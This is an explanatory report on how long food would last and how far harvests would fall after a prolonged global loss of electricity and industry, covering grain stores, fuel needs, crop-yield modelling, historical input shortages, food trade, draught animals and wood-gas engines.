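How long stocks must last depends on when the failure happens. In a hypothetical northern region, the farmland feeds a city of one million people and nobody else. Farmers there sow grain at the end of April and harvest 540,000 tonnes at the end of August. A person can get by for a while on about 600 grams of grain a day, so the city needs 18,000 tonnes a month. People and animals together normally use 45,000 tonnes a month, since harvests are roughly two and a half times what people need. Just before the harvest, the region's stores are down to 54,000 tonnes, enough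 to feed the city's people for three months. That is less than half of Cole et al.'s European average, to allow for grain that nobody can reach.

If the power fails just before the harvest, nearly all of the next year's food is still standing in the fields. The city can eat until the end of November from its stores, and it needs another nine months of grain to reach the following harvest:

9 × 18,000 = 162,000 tonnes

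This is 30% of the crop, and at six tonnes a hectare, farmers would have to cut 27,000 hectares to harvest it. Combine harvesters burn about 20 litres of diesel per hectare, so the job would take about 540,000 litres, or 18 road tankers. That is a small amount of fuel, but it has to reach the right farms within a few weeks of the blackout, before rain and birds ruin the crop. The grain must also be dry enough to store, so without electric dryers farmers would have to wait for dry weather and risk losing some of the crop.

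If the power fails just after sowing, the stores still hold the grain that people and animals would have used between May and August:

54,000 + 4 × 45,000 = 234,000 tonnes

That would feed the people for 13 months, or the people and animals for about five. Either way, the food would last until the harvest four months away, and the region has the summer to organise labour and fuel for it. The coming crop would probably be smaller, because farmers would have only leftover fertiliser. Even so, the city is much safer than in August, when the crop is ready but hardly any of it is in storage. The advantage is even greater where farmers sow wheat in autumn, because they sow it a few weeks after the last harvest.

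A city that relies on imported food would be worse off at any time of year. It might have only the month's supply that Cole et al. count in homes, shops and warehouses, and its people couldn't make up the shortfall from nearby fields.

### Transport, milling and water

The city can use grain stored in a silo only if someone transports it and people have water to cook it. The table gives rough engineering estimates of the diesel needed each day for the same million people.

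| Task | Assumptions | Diesel (litres a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 600 tonnes of grain | 20 lorries, each travelling 100 km and back | 1,400 |
| Milling the grain | Ordinary flour mills running on generators | 13,000 |
| Pumping drinking water | 15 litres per person, raised 50 metres | 900 |

The total is about 15,000 litres of diesel a day, or one road tanker every two days. Over a year, that is between five and six litres per person. Normal farming uses nearly 16 litres per person a year, averaged over the world's population, and the world's above-ground diesel stock is about 21 litres per person. A year of farming and these three tasks would therefore use practically all of it, leaving almost nothing for hospitals, ships or the crews repairing the grid.

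People could stretch the supply by boiling grain whole instead of milling it, though this takes more firewood unless they soak the grain first. A household hand mill grinds roughly six kilograms an hour, or one person's daily ration in about six minutes, but few homes have one. Petrol vans could replace the lorries. Carrying a tonne at a time, they would burn about 12,000 litres of petrol a day to deliver the city's grain, well within the city's share of the world's petrol stock. This supports Moersdorf and colleagues' assumption that some transport could continue through the first year.

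Aid agencies often use 15 litres per person a day as an emergency minimum, about a tenth of normal household use in many rich countries. Pumping that little water takes little energy. But mains leak, and keeping them under pressure takes far more water than people would drink. Crews would probably have to supply public taps near the waterworks or send out tankers, and people would have to carry the water home and boil it if treatment had stopped.

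### Chilled food and the freezer attacks of 2026

Refrigerated food would spoil first. A closed household refrigerator stays cold enough for about four hours without power and a full freezer for about two days, so people would have to eat or cook the food quickly. In a northern winter, they could store it outside instead.

In autumn 2026, cyberattacks spoiled chilled food across Europe without cutting the electricity. On the night of 11 October, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, forced them into a continuous defrost cycle and set temperatures as high as 50 °C. The French finance minister told Parliament that the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets and posed no risk to food supplies (Charlton and Durbin, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*, 2026). A second wave on 2 November hit at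 least eight countries (CNA, *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe*, 2026). Nobody has established who was responsible, or whether the same people carried out both attacks.

The weak point was old equipment. *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026) reports that most of the Danfoss controllers hit in France were discontinued models or ran outdated software. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, had phased out one model in 2016 and declared another obsolete in 2021. Attackers also got into controllers made by the American company Copeland. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords (Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis, 2026, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*).

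Press reports put the damage at tons of food, worth millions of euros. *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that one shop in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost tens of thousands of euros and another lost more than 200,000. These figures come from early, unconfirmed accounts on a small French website. Losses of 200,000 euros at all 700 French shops would total 140 million, well above the reported millions, so most shops probably lost far less.

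Shops coped fairly well. Attackers reached 80 of the 2,000 stores in the French chain Coopérative U, and most of those kept their refrigeration working. In the second wave, Carrefour had trouble at 15 of its 700 Belgian stores but kept them all open because only a few units in each had failed (ABC News, *European grocery chains' freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks*, 2026). Staff threw away food that had warmed up, and 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland discarded chilled and frozen goods as a precaution. A technician for an Athens butcher needed two hours to regain control of one unit, and the shop then disconnected its refrigerators from the Wi-Fi. Repairs were harder in Belgium, where an installation company found that the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software (Martin, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*,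 2026).

Investigators have not shown that AI played any part. On 2 November a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre told Martin that the centre did not yet know whether AI was involved, though she was worried about attackers' growing use of it. The next day, Chan and colleagues quoted Paul Chichester, director of operations at the British centre, as saying that "this wasn't an AI attack". A security executive at Darktrace agreed and added that the methods did not require AI.

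These attacks did much less harm than a blackout would, because neighbouring shops stayed open and suppliers could replace the spoiled stock within days. But they are a real, small-scale example of a shared weakness disabling equipment in many countries at once. *Sweden's Freezer Hack* (Teige, 2026) reports that the second wave happened even though Sweden's cyber centre had already alerted businesses individually, and that the Swedish chain Coop had planned an upgrade that came too late for seven of its stores.

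### Animals that farmers could not keep

Livestock are also a food reserve, but a costly one to maintain on grain. A fattening pig eats about 2.5 kilograms of feed a day, as much as four people on the emergency ration. If it yields 60 kilograms of meat and fat, at about 2,500 kilocalories (kcal) a kilogram, and its feed contains 3,400 kcal a kilogram, it eats the food value of its own carcass in:

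(60 × 2,500) ÷ (2.5 × 3,400) ≈ 18 days

A farmer who expects to wait longer than that before anyone can eat the pig would save food by killing it at once, even if the meat rotted. The break-even point would come later if the pig lived on scraps or got just enough feed to keep it alive.

Moersdorf and colleagues assume, as Cole et al. do, that people would slaughter most animals that can't work. What happened in the United States in 2020 suggests this would be hard to do without waste. When covid outbreaks closed several large slaughterhouses that spring, the country's capacity to process pigs temporarily fell by roughly 40%. Farmers killed healthy animals on their farms, and much of the meat went uneaten, even though electricity and cold storage were still working.

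In a blackout, people would have to slaughter most animals on farms or in villages. A hundred people eating 300 grams each a day could finish a pig in two days, so small groups could eat much of the meat fresh if enough people lived nearby or farmers could move the animals to them. Chickens are easier because a household can take one home alive and eat it in a day. People could dry leftover lean meat, but fatty pork goes rancid and keeps better with plenty of salt.

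Slaughtering cattle and sheep is less urgent where there is grass. Farmers could leave them grazing through the summer and kill the surplus in late autumn, when the pasture stops growing and the weather is cold enough to keep the meat. Northern European farmers did this for centuries before refrigeration.

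## How far harvests would fall

Stored grain and surplus livestock would last for months at best. People would then depend on new harvests, grown with few or no industrial inputs (fertiliser, pesticide, fuel, machinery and pumped water). Moersdorf and colleagues made the first detailed map of how far wheat, maize, rice and soybean harvests might fall under these conditions.

### How the crop model works

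Nobody can switch off the world's farm inputs to see what happens, so the researchers compared places that already use different amounts. They divided farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yield around 2010, the nitrogen from fertiliser and manure, the amount of pesticide, the irrigated share of the cropland, and whether farmers used machines. They also included temperature, moisture and soil, which affect yields whatever farmers do. They then fitted this equation to each crop:

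ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here μ is the yield that the model expects in a cell, each x is an input or a local condition, and each β is the strength of its effect, estimated from the data. Real yields scatter around μ in a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that suits quantities that can't fall below zero. Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing pumped water left 60% of a crop and losing machinery left 80%, losing both would leave:

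0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

Moersdorf and colleagues made their forecast by putting smaller inputs into the fitted equation. In phase 1, the first year, tractors run on stored diesel, but pumped irrigation stops at once and farmers have only leftover fertiliser and pesticide. In phase 2, which begins in the second year, the machines stop too and the only nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle. The model includes one animal for every five hectares, producing about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or 8 kilograms per hectare, compared with the roughly 70 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen per hectare that farmers now apply on average.

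For phase 1, the researchers took the projected world surplus of nitrogen in 2020, in kilotonnes, and divided it by the amount that farmers were expected to use:

14,477 ÷ 118,763 ≈ 12%

They had no figure for leftover pesticide, so they assumed a similar share.

The 12% surplus, which comes from a 2017 outlook by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), may be mostly spare factory capacity rather than stored fertiliser. An earlier edition, *World fertilizer trends and outlook to 2018* (2015), defines the "potential balance" as the difference between what factories could produce and what the world would use. If the 2017 edition used the same definition, most of the surplus would be useless without electricity. Real stocks depend on the season, because dealers and farmers fill their stores before planting and empty them soon afterwards. If the power failed when stores were low, first-year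 losses would be closer to those in phase 2.

### The predicted losses

The last column gives the input with the largest effect on each crop when its use falls from the highest level in the data to zero and everything else stays the same.

| Crop | Loss in phase 1 | Loss in phase 2 | Input with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | Nitrogen (45%) |
| Maize | 30% | 48% | Irrigation (40%) |
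| Rice | 32% | 35% | Nitrogen (45% or 18%) |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% | Machinery (36%) |

The paper gives two figures for the effect of nitrogen on rice, one of which was presumably meant for maize. Soybean, a legume, needs little nitrogen fertiliser, so it yields well in the first year, but its yield falls sharply when the machines stop.

Africa has the smallest losses, about 26% on average over the two phases, because many of its farmers already use few inputs. Asia loses about 32%. Europe and South America lose about 25% in phase 1 and 44% in phase 2, while North America and Oceania lose about 30% and then 48%. In some intensively farmed areas, including much of Central Europe, yields fall by up to 75%.

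Harvests would be much worse in the second year, so the timing of repairs matters a great deal. Florian Jehn, one of the researchers, said in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (2024) that many of the worst predictions would not come true if power returned within a few months, because factories could make fertiliser and fuel again.

### How far to trust the model

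The model accounts for only part of the variation in yields. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest with McFadden's ρ², which measures how much better a model fits than one that predicts the same average everywhere. The scores range from 0.32 for soybean to 0.47 for maize. The researchers' rule of thumb that 0.2 to 0.4 is excellent is a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts yields, because the economist Daniel McFadden proposed it for models of people's choices, such as whether to travel by bus or car. Data on machinery and pesticides were missing for many cells, especially in Africa, and the researchers had to infer machine use from how farmers till the soil.

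The model wrongly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% if farmers stopped using pesticides. The researchers suggest that poorly matched data may be the cause. The error could also arise because farmers spray most where pests are worst, which makes pesticides appear to reduce yields. Either way, the predicted loss for rice is too small. If the error inflated phase 2 yields by 10%, correcting it would raise the predicted loss from 35% to 41%.

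The estimates of the most extreme local losses have another weakness. Moersdorf and colleagues subtract the yield their model predicts without inputs from the yield farmers actually got, rather than from the yield the model predicts with inputs. Suppose a farmer harvests ten tonnes per hectare where the model predicts eight with inputs and five without. The paper's method gives a loss of 50%, but the fall from eight to five is only 37.5%. Such errors largely cancel out across the world, except that the researchers reset any predicted gain to zero, which makes the average loss somewhat too large. In a single high-yielding district the errors may not cancel, so the 75% loss could be partly an artefact of the method.

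The more basic problem is that a farm that never had industrial inputs differs from one that suddenly loses them. A farmer in Malawi who has always worked by hand has suitable tools, seeds and skills, while a farmer in Iowa who loses diesel and fertiliser has none of these and far too much land to work by hand. But the Iowa farmer's soil would still hold phosphorus and some nitrogen from earlier years, so yields might fall more slowly than the model predicts.

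An experiment at Rothamsted in England gives an idea of how far harvests could eventually fall without fertiliser. Researchers there have grown wheat on one strip of land without fertiliser or manure since 1843. Even with tractors, it yields only about a tonne per hectare, over 80% less than fertilised strips in the same field, which yield six tonnes or more. The gap took many years to develop, though, and farmers who spread manure and grew legumes would harvest more.

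### Hybrid seed and other missing factors

Moersdorf and colleagues expect the true loss to be larger than their estimate, mainly because they had no worldwide data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' skills. They also assume people can make and distribute enough hand tools, and that working animals are healthy and have enough to eat.

Hybrid maize would be a particular problem, as Pearce warned. Companies make the seed by inbreeding two lines of maize for several generations and then crossing them. Plants grown from saved seed typically yield a fifth to a third less. A farmer who lost a quarter of the yield this way, on top of the 48% in the model, would keep:

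0.52 × 0.75 = 39%

The total loss would be 61%. Farmers could plant traditional varieties instead, but Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there may not be enough of that seed for all the land. Wheat and soybean are easier to replant from saved seed because they mostly pollinate themselves, so the seed grows into plants much like the parents. But farmers sow roughly 150 kilograms of wheat per hectare, so if they harvest only 1.8 tonnes per hectare, they have to save a twelfth of it for the next sowing, even when people are hungry.

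Some factors the model leaves out would raise harvests, including crop rotation and other sources of fertiliser such as human waste. A person excretes about 4 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so 8.2 billion people produce about 33 million tonnes, equal to 28% of the synthetic nitrogen that farmers use now. Each year's total is more than twice the leftover stock assumed for phase 1. Farmers could use only part of this nitrogen, because much of it would escape into the air or remain in cities, and untreated waste spreads disease.

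### Countries that lost their inputs

Three countries have lost a large part of their farm inputs within a few years. Their experience is a useful check on the model, although each could still import food.

| Country | Inputs lost | Change in harvest | Effect on people | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1990s | About four-fifths of fertiliser, most imported oil, much of the electricity | Grain fell by about half | Roughly 240,000 to 1 million excess deaths | Partial after more than a decade |
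| Cuba, 1990s | About three-quarters of imported fertiliser, about half of oil | Sugar fell by about half, rice by more | Average weight loss of about 5 kg, no famine | About ten years for food intake |
| Sri Lanka, 2021 | Imported synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, for about seven months | Main rice crop fell by a third or more | No famine, but over a quarter of people short of food in 2022 | Most of the way by 2023 |

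North Korea in the 1990s is the closest match to a long blackout. Its farms used a lot of fertiliser and electrically pumped water, and they depended on cheap oil and spare parts from the Soviet Union. When those supplies collapsed after 1990, the shortages made each other worse. Electric trains carried most freight, so power cuts delayed the coal that power stations and fertiliser factories needed. By the late 1990s, most of the country's tractors stood idle for lack of fuel and parts.

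The harvest fell about as far as the model predicts for maize in phase 2, but lack of inputs was not the only cause. Floods in 1995 and 1996 destroyed crops and stored grain, and a drought followed in 1997. The state stopped delivering rations to many people, and hunger was worst in the industrial towns of the north-east, which grew little food.

Estimates of deaths in North Korea's famine vary widely because outsiders have to reconstruct them from censuses and surveys. The demographers Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek put the excess deaths between 1993 and 2000 at 240,000 to 420,000, while Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated 600,000 to 1 million for the second half of the decade. Together, these estimates range from about 1% to 5% of a population of about 22 million. In a 1998 survey, 62% of young children were too short for their age, a sign of long-term hunger. Food aid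 reached about a third of the population at its peak, and without it, as in a worldwide disaster, the toll would probably have been higher. Still, the combination of a halved harvest, floods and a government that failed to feed many of its people killed far fewer than nine in ten.

Cuba lost its Soviet supplies at the same time and avoided famine. It kept more of its oil and fertiliser, went on importing food, and rationed what it had. The average Cuban's food supply still fell by about a third, from around 2,900 kcal a day to 1,900 kcal in 1993. More than 50,000 people developed nerve damage, often affecting their eyesight, which doctors linked to poor diet. Deaths among older people rose. Later in the decade, deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell, which researchers have attributed partly to weight loss. City gardens supplied many more vegetables, but Cuba still imported much of its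 staple food.

Sri Lanka is the clearest test of losing farm chemicals alone. In spring 2021 the government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides and told farmers to use organic methods. The country had far too little compost to replace the fertiliser, and officials rejected a large shipment of organic fertiliser from China as contaminated. The government largely lifted the ban in November, too late for much of the main rice crop, which farmers harvested early in 2022. A currency crisis then made fertiliser and fuel scarce for another year.

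In that main crop, farmers lost about as much rice as the model predicts for phase 2, although most still had machines, seed and irrigation water. This is a second reason to think 35% is too low for rice. It also supports Justus Wesseler, a Dutch-based agricultural economist, who told Advanced Science News that organic farming was not the solution and that farmers respond to economic incentives, not commands. Farmers might manage better if they had several years to build up compost and plant legumes, but they would not have that time in a sudden blackout.

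### The fertiliser shortage of 2026

Another test began in 2026, when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. FAO's *Protracted Strait of Hormuz crisis could turn into global agrifood catastrophe* (2026) says that 20% to 45% of exports of key farm inputs depend on the strait, and warns of lower yields later in the year and in 2027. World fertiliser trade was 20% to 25% lower from January to April than a year earlier, according to Farming News' *Global food commodity market trends face rising geopolitical and weather risks* (2026). The tonnages in the Oman Observer (2026), from the same FAO report, imply a drop of 29%. Prices rose by a quarter on average between February and May.

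The fertilizer shortage has lasted longer for some nutrients than for others. By September, nitrogen prices were returning to their pre-war levels while phosphate remained scarce, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026). Wongcha-um and Ghoshal's *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (2026) reported that shipments from the Gulf were still largely halted more than six months into the war. At the end of October, the region's fertilizer exports were down by 70%, according to Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026).

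So far the effect on harvests looks small. On 4 December, FAO forecast a world cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes for 2026, only 1.7% less than the year before, and it did not blame the fall on fertiliser. In November, FAO (2026) forecast that wheat and maize harvests would stay above their five-year averages. It expected rice production to fall for the first time in four seasons, because of lower profits for growers and weather linked to El Niño.

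The full effect of the 2026 fertiliser shortage may not appear until 2027. High fertiliser and fuel costs are already discouraging planting in several large producing countries, and South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize, partly because of the weather. But farmers in 2026 lost only part of their supply and could still buy fertiliser at a higher price, so their harvests are a poor guide to a year in which farmers lose pumped water and 88% of their nitrogen.

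### How much food would be left

Cole et al. (2016) estimated that the world grew 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food a year and needed 1.5 billion, so it could lose a little over 60% of its harvest and still grow enough for everyone. Harvests and population have both grown by about a tenth since then, so the percentage still holds.

The table applies several possible losses to that budget. The first two rows weight the losses estimated by Moersdorf and colleagues by the size of each crop. The third row replaces their figures for rice and maize with those worked out above, 41% for rice and 61% for maize. The maize figure assumes that all maize is grown from hybrid seed.

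| Case | Average loss | Food left (billion tonnes) | Share of human need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 30% | 2.7 | 177% |
| Phase 2 | 45% | 2.1 | 139% |
| Phase 2 with larger losses of rice and maize | 51% | 1.9 | 124% |
| Cole et al.'s estimate | 60% | 1.5 | 101% |

On these figures there would be enough food in every case, but only if people stopped using crops for animal feed and fuel. If those uses still took 45% of crops, as they do now, the crops left for people in phase 2 would meet only about 77% of need, plus whatever the meat and milk provided. The surplus could also disappear if farmers lacked tools, seed or skills. In phase 2, losing another 28% of the remaining harvest would eliminate it.

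The new estimates greatly change the outlook for Europe, where Cole et al. expected only 1,300 kcal per person a day, a seventh of today's harvest. With a loss of 44%, the same method gives:

1,300 × 7 × 0.56 ≈ 5,100 kcal

Europe would then have more than twice what its people need. Even if the 75% loss applied to the whole continent, it would have about 2,300 kcal per person per day, just over the 2,100 needed. Whether Europe could feed itself would therefore depend on how closely and how quickly its fields came to resemble the unfertilised strip at Rothamsted. Asia would have about 3,000 kcal instead of 2,200. Africa would still fall short, with about 1,700, because its harvests are already small relative to its population.

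### What would happen to food trade

Africa's shortage would matter less if other continents could send it grain. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how much trade would survive a global catastrophic infrastructure loss. It starts with the main flows of wheat, maize, rice and soybean between countries in 2022, and cuts each country's exports by the percentage its yields fall in phase 2. A country whose yields fell by 30% would export 30% less to each of its customers.

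In this model, most countries lose between 25% and 50% of their food imports. Losses for individual crops are mostly 20% to 30% for wheat and rice and 20% to 40% for soybean, but some African and European countries lose 40% to 60% of their wheat imports. Most countries keep the same main trading partners, but Britain, Ireland, Iran, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo depend on an entirely different group of countries for wheat. Russia slightly overtakes the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter because its farmers use fewer inputs.

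Jehn and colleagues describe these losses as a minimum, because they left out export bans and the loss of transport. Exporters would probably feed their own people first. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, uses 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 40%, in the model it still exports 18 tonnes. But it would have only 60 tonnes, less than the 70 it used before, so it could keep exporting only if it used even less grain at home, for example by slaughtering livestock. In 2026, China, Russia, Türkiye and Egypt limited fertiliser exports to protect their own markets, according to the Oman Observer, even though their factories still had power.

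The countries in most danger are those that import much of their grain and feed little of it to animals. A country that grows half its grain and imports the rest would keep 53% to 65% of its supply if its harvest fell by 45% and its imports by 25% to 50%. A rich country might cover that gap by giving up most of its meat. In a poor country, where people already eat most of the grain, the same loss would cause famine unless more food arrived from abroad.

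## Whether animals, hand labour and wood could replace machines

The harvest estimates assume that somebody prepares the fields, which by the second year would have to be done with little or no diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues model machinery as either available or unavailable, and assume that the necessary oxen, ploughs and experience are already in place. Cole et al. accept that tools and skills would take time to arrive, but don't estimate how long.

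### Enough cattle, too few trained ones

The world has plenty of animals. Cole et al. count 1,400 million cattle and 1,725 million hectares of cultivated land, or one animal for every 1.2 hectares. A typical pre-industrial draught animal (one that pulls ploughs or carts) worked 7.4 hectares, so the number needed is:

1,725 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 233 million

At the more cautious 5 hectares per animal that Moersdorf and colleagues use, it is 345 million, about a quarter of all cattle.

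The cautious figure of 5 hectares per animal is probably the better one, because most of the work falls in a few weeks. A pair of oxen ploughs roughly 0.3 hectares a day, so at 5 hectares per animal it needs 33 days to plough its 10 hectares. At 7.4 hectares per animal it needs 49 days, which is too long for a short northern spring unless farmers also plough in autumn. *Productivity of pre-modern agriculture in the Cucuteni-Trypillia area* (2015), a model of prehistoric farming in eastern Europe, also finds that preparing land for sowing puts the most pressure on a farmer's time. Over the whole year the animals have time to spare. Ploughing 10 hectares takes a pair only about 200 hours, while *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) estimates that an average draught animal did the equivalent of 900 hours of full-intensity work a year in the United States in 1850 and does 600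 in modern India.

Few of these cattle have ever pulled anything. Estimates from the 1980s and 1990s put the world's working animals, including buffalo, horses and donkeys, at 300 to 400 million, and tractors have replaced many since then. Most of the remaining working animals live in South Asia, Africa and other places that already farm with them. Elsewhere, handlers would have to start with beef and dairy animals. Handlers usually prefer steers or calm cows between two and four years old, and teaching them basic ploughing takes around four to six weeks of daily training. Dairy cows are used to people, but a cow that pulls a plough needs more feed and gives less milk.

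Some big grain producers don't have enough cattle to work their fields. Russia sows about 80 million hectares and would need 16 million working animals if each worked 5 hectares. It has about 17 million cattle, but that includes calves too young to work. Canada would need about 7.6 million animals and has only about 4.5 million adult cows, though steers would add to that. Cole et al. suggest moving animals to where they are needed, which is practical within a region because cattle can walk 15 or 20 kilometres a day.

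Farmers would also have to choose their future oxen before the mass slaughter that both studies assume. If people ate the calm, healthy animals first, farmers would have to rely on calves born after the blackout, which could not do even light work until they were about two years old.

### Labour by hand, by animal and by tractor

The table shows how many hours of human work a hectare of grain has taken with different equipment. The maize figures for Mexico come from the ecologist David Pimentel, and those for American wheat from the US Department of Agriculture.

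| Equipment | Crop and place | Hours of work per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tools only | Maize, Mexico | 1,144 |
| Oxen, with much of the work still by hand | Maize, Mexico | 383 |
| Animal-drawn plough, hand sowing and harvest | Wheat, United States, about 1830 | 125–150 |
| Horse-drawn ploughs, seeders and reapers | Wheat, United States, about 1890 | 20–25 |
| Tractors and combine harvesters | Wheat or maize, United States, late 20th century | 3–10 |

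Maize needs more weeding than wheat, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, good horse-drawn machines save far more labour than the animals alone. Cole et al. expect animals to pull harvesting machines eventually, but probably not until several years after the catastrophe.

The world has enough people to farm by hand. If a worker puts in 1,500 hours a year, growing grain on all of today's farmland with hand tools would take:

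1,725 million × 1,144 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 1.3 billion workers

Nearly 900 million people worldwide already work in agriculture, but the United States has fewer than three million farm workers. It would need about 90 million with hand tools, or 30 million with oxen, to farm the roughly 120 million hectares it harvests. These estimates are based on experienced farmers, and beginners would work more slowly.

### One mechanised county before its second sowing

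A hypothetical county illustrates what replacing machines would involve. It grows wheat on 100,000 hectares and has 20,000 residents, half of them fit for heavy work. The power fails in early May, just after sowing. Stored diesel covers that year's harvest, but none is left for the next sowing, in April, 50 weeks after the blackout.

| Need | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Working animals | 5 hectares each | 20,000 |
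| Ploughs and yokes | One of each per pair | 10,000 of each |
| Iron | 20 kg per plough | 200 tonnes |
| Plough makers | Two people take two days per plough, over 250 days | 80 workshops |
| Yoke makers | One day per yoke, over 250 days | 40 carpenters |
| Ploughing teams | One driver per pair | 10,000 people |
| Harvest workers with scythes | Four days' work per hectare, within 20 days | 20,000 people |

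Iron is the easiest material to find, since about 220 scrapped cars contain enough steel. Cole et al. suggest taking steel from landfills or making ploughs of wood. Workshops would be harder to find, but a county full of farm machinery has many people who can weld, and a petrol generator can power a welder. Scythe blades are more difficult to make because they are thin, hard and usually forged by specialists. A sickle is easier to make, but cutting the wheat with one takes at least twice as long.

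Training so many drivers depends on how fast the skill spreads. Say ten residents have worked with oxen, and each can supervise two beginners, who each train one pair of animals in five weeks. Those beginners then teach others, so the number of trained drivers triples every round. After six rounds the county has:

10 × 3⁶ = 7,290 drivers

Seven rounds of training would take 35 weeks and give the county more than the 10,000 trained people it needs, so it could wait until August to begin. If each teacher could supervise only one beginner, the number of trained people would just double each round, and reaching 10,000 would take ten rounds, or all 50 weeks. A grain county might also have only half the cattle it needs and have to bring in the rest.

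The county's residents would be in little danger because they could feed themselves from less than 3% of the land. At 1.8 tonnes per hectare, and after saving a twelfth for seed, the full area yields about 165,000 tonnes, enough for 750,000 people at 600 grams a day. If the residents ploughed only half the full area, about 375,000 people in the cities would lose their bread. Those cities could easily supply the missing 10,000 harvest workers, who would need transport, beds, food and scythes for three weeks.

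Setting aside some diesel would help more than almost anything else. Combine harvesters need about 20 litres per hectare, so two million litres would be enough to bring in the whole crop without the 20,000 harvest workers. A county short of fuel should therefore plough with animals and keep its diesel for the harvest.

### Draught animals in a nuclear winter

The most detailed estimate of what draught animals could do worldwide is for a worse disaster. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) model a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and also stops industry. Using the animals in each country, people could grow winter wheat on over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and clear another 120 million, mostly in the tropics. They would grow 8.3 billion tonnes over seven years. Production would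 eventually reach 80% of the calories people need, but only 30% of the need would be met, because the animals would eat a quarter of the wheat and trade would have collapsed. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, enough to feed over half the world's people by the fourth year, but that seems not to account for the loss of trade.

Comparing these results with the food budget for an ordinary blackout gives a rough idea of how much of the damage comes from the cold. Losing industrial inputs cuts the potential food supply from about 250% of human need to 139% in phase 2. In Monteiro and colleagues' scenario, with no industry and much less sunlight, it is 80% at best. The cold and the land that nobody can plough therefore reduce the supply by about another 60 percentage points, roughly half as much as the loss of industry. But production reaches 80% only eventually, and the cold does more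 harm in the worst years. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) simulates maize in a nuclear winter, and ScienceAlert's *A nuclear winter could destroy much of the world's food supply* reports a worst-case fall of 87%, including 7 points from ultraviolet light.

The animals' feed matters even with normal sunlight. If they ate a quarter of the phase 2 harvest, the food left for people would fall from 139% of need to:

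139% × 0.75 ≈ 104%

With the larger losses of rice and maize it would fall from 124% to 93%, which is too little. This is close to the worst case, because in an ordinary blackout animals could live largely on grass and straw, as Cole et al. assume. At two kilograms of grain a day for 100 working days, 345 million animals would eat about 70 million tonnes, around 3% of the harvest. However, the quarter is plausible for farms that rely on grain-fed horses. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their harvested land to feed horses and mules.

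### How an engine runs on wood

Wood gasification, which means heating wood with too little air to burn it completely, could keep some engines running without oil. In the common downdraft design, the air and gas move downwards through the wood:

1. The operator fills a sealed hopper with dry blocks or chips and lights the bottom. Heat from the fire drives off the remaining water.
2. Lower down, at several hundred degrees, the wood breaks down into charcoal, gases and tar vapour.
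3. A limited supply of air burns some of these at over 1,000 °C, which also destroys most of the tar.
4. The hot carbon dioxide and steam pass through glowing charcoal and turn into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which can burn again.
5. The gas goes through a cooler and a filter, mixes with air and enters the engine.

About half of wood gas is nitrogen from the air, so an engine running on it typically loses a third or more of its power. Tar is the main technical problem because it clogs valves. Downdraft gasifiers are the most widely used type because they make relatively little tar, according to Growing the Commons, which publishes guides to small systems. Dutch John, a hobbyist who fitted a gasifier to his Volvo, told Low-tech Magazine (2010) that making wood gas is not that hard but that "producing clean wood gas is another thing". Wood gas also contains carbon monoxide, which is poisonous,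 and leaks killed people during the Second World War.

Europe used the method on a large scale in that war, when petrol was scarce. Sweden went from about a thousand vehicles running on wood or charcoal gas at the end of 1939 to roughly 70,000 by early 1942, and Germany had about half a million by the end of the war. Make's *Lost Knowledge* mentions an alleged 3,000 filling stations where drivers could pick up firewood. Sweden's conversion took more than two years, even though its factories had electricity. But simple gasifiers can be built without a factory. In 1989 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency published plans for a gasifier made from metal bins, drums and pipe fittings, a design engineers had tested on a tractor.

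Petrol engines need few changes to run on wood gas. Most tractors and heavy lorries have diesel engines, which lack spark plugs and still need a little diesel each time they fire, because compression alone doesn't reliably ignite wood gas. Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024), in *Wood Gasification*, estimate that the world's fuel stocks could keep producing and transporting food for an average of 195 days at current rates. With gasifiers, fuller use of vehicles and lower food consumption, this rises to 757 days, with an 80% range of 382 to 1,501. That would cover two more sowings in most places. Diesel runs out first in every scenario, and eating less extends the diesel supply more than any other measure, so wood accounts for only part of the increase.

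### Electricity from adapted cars

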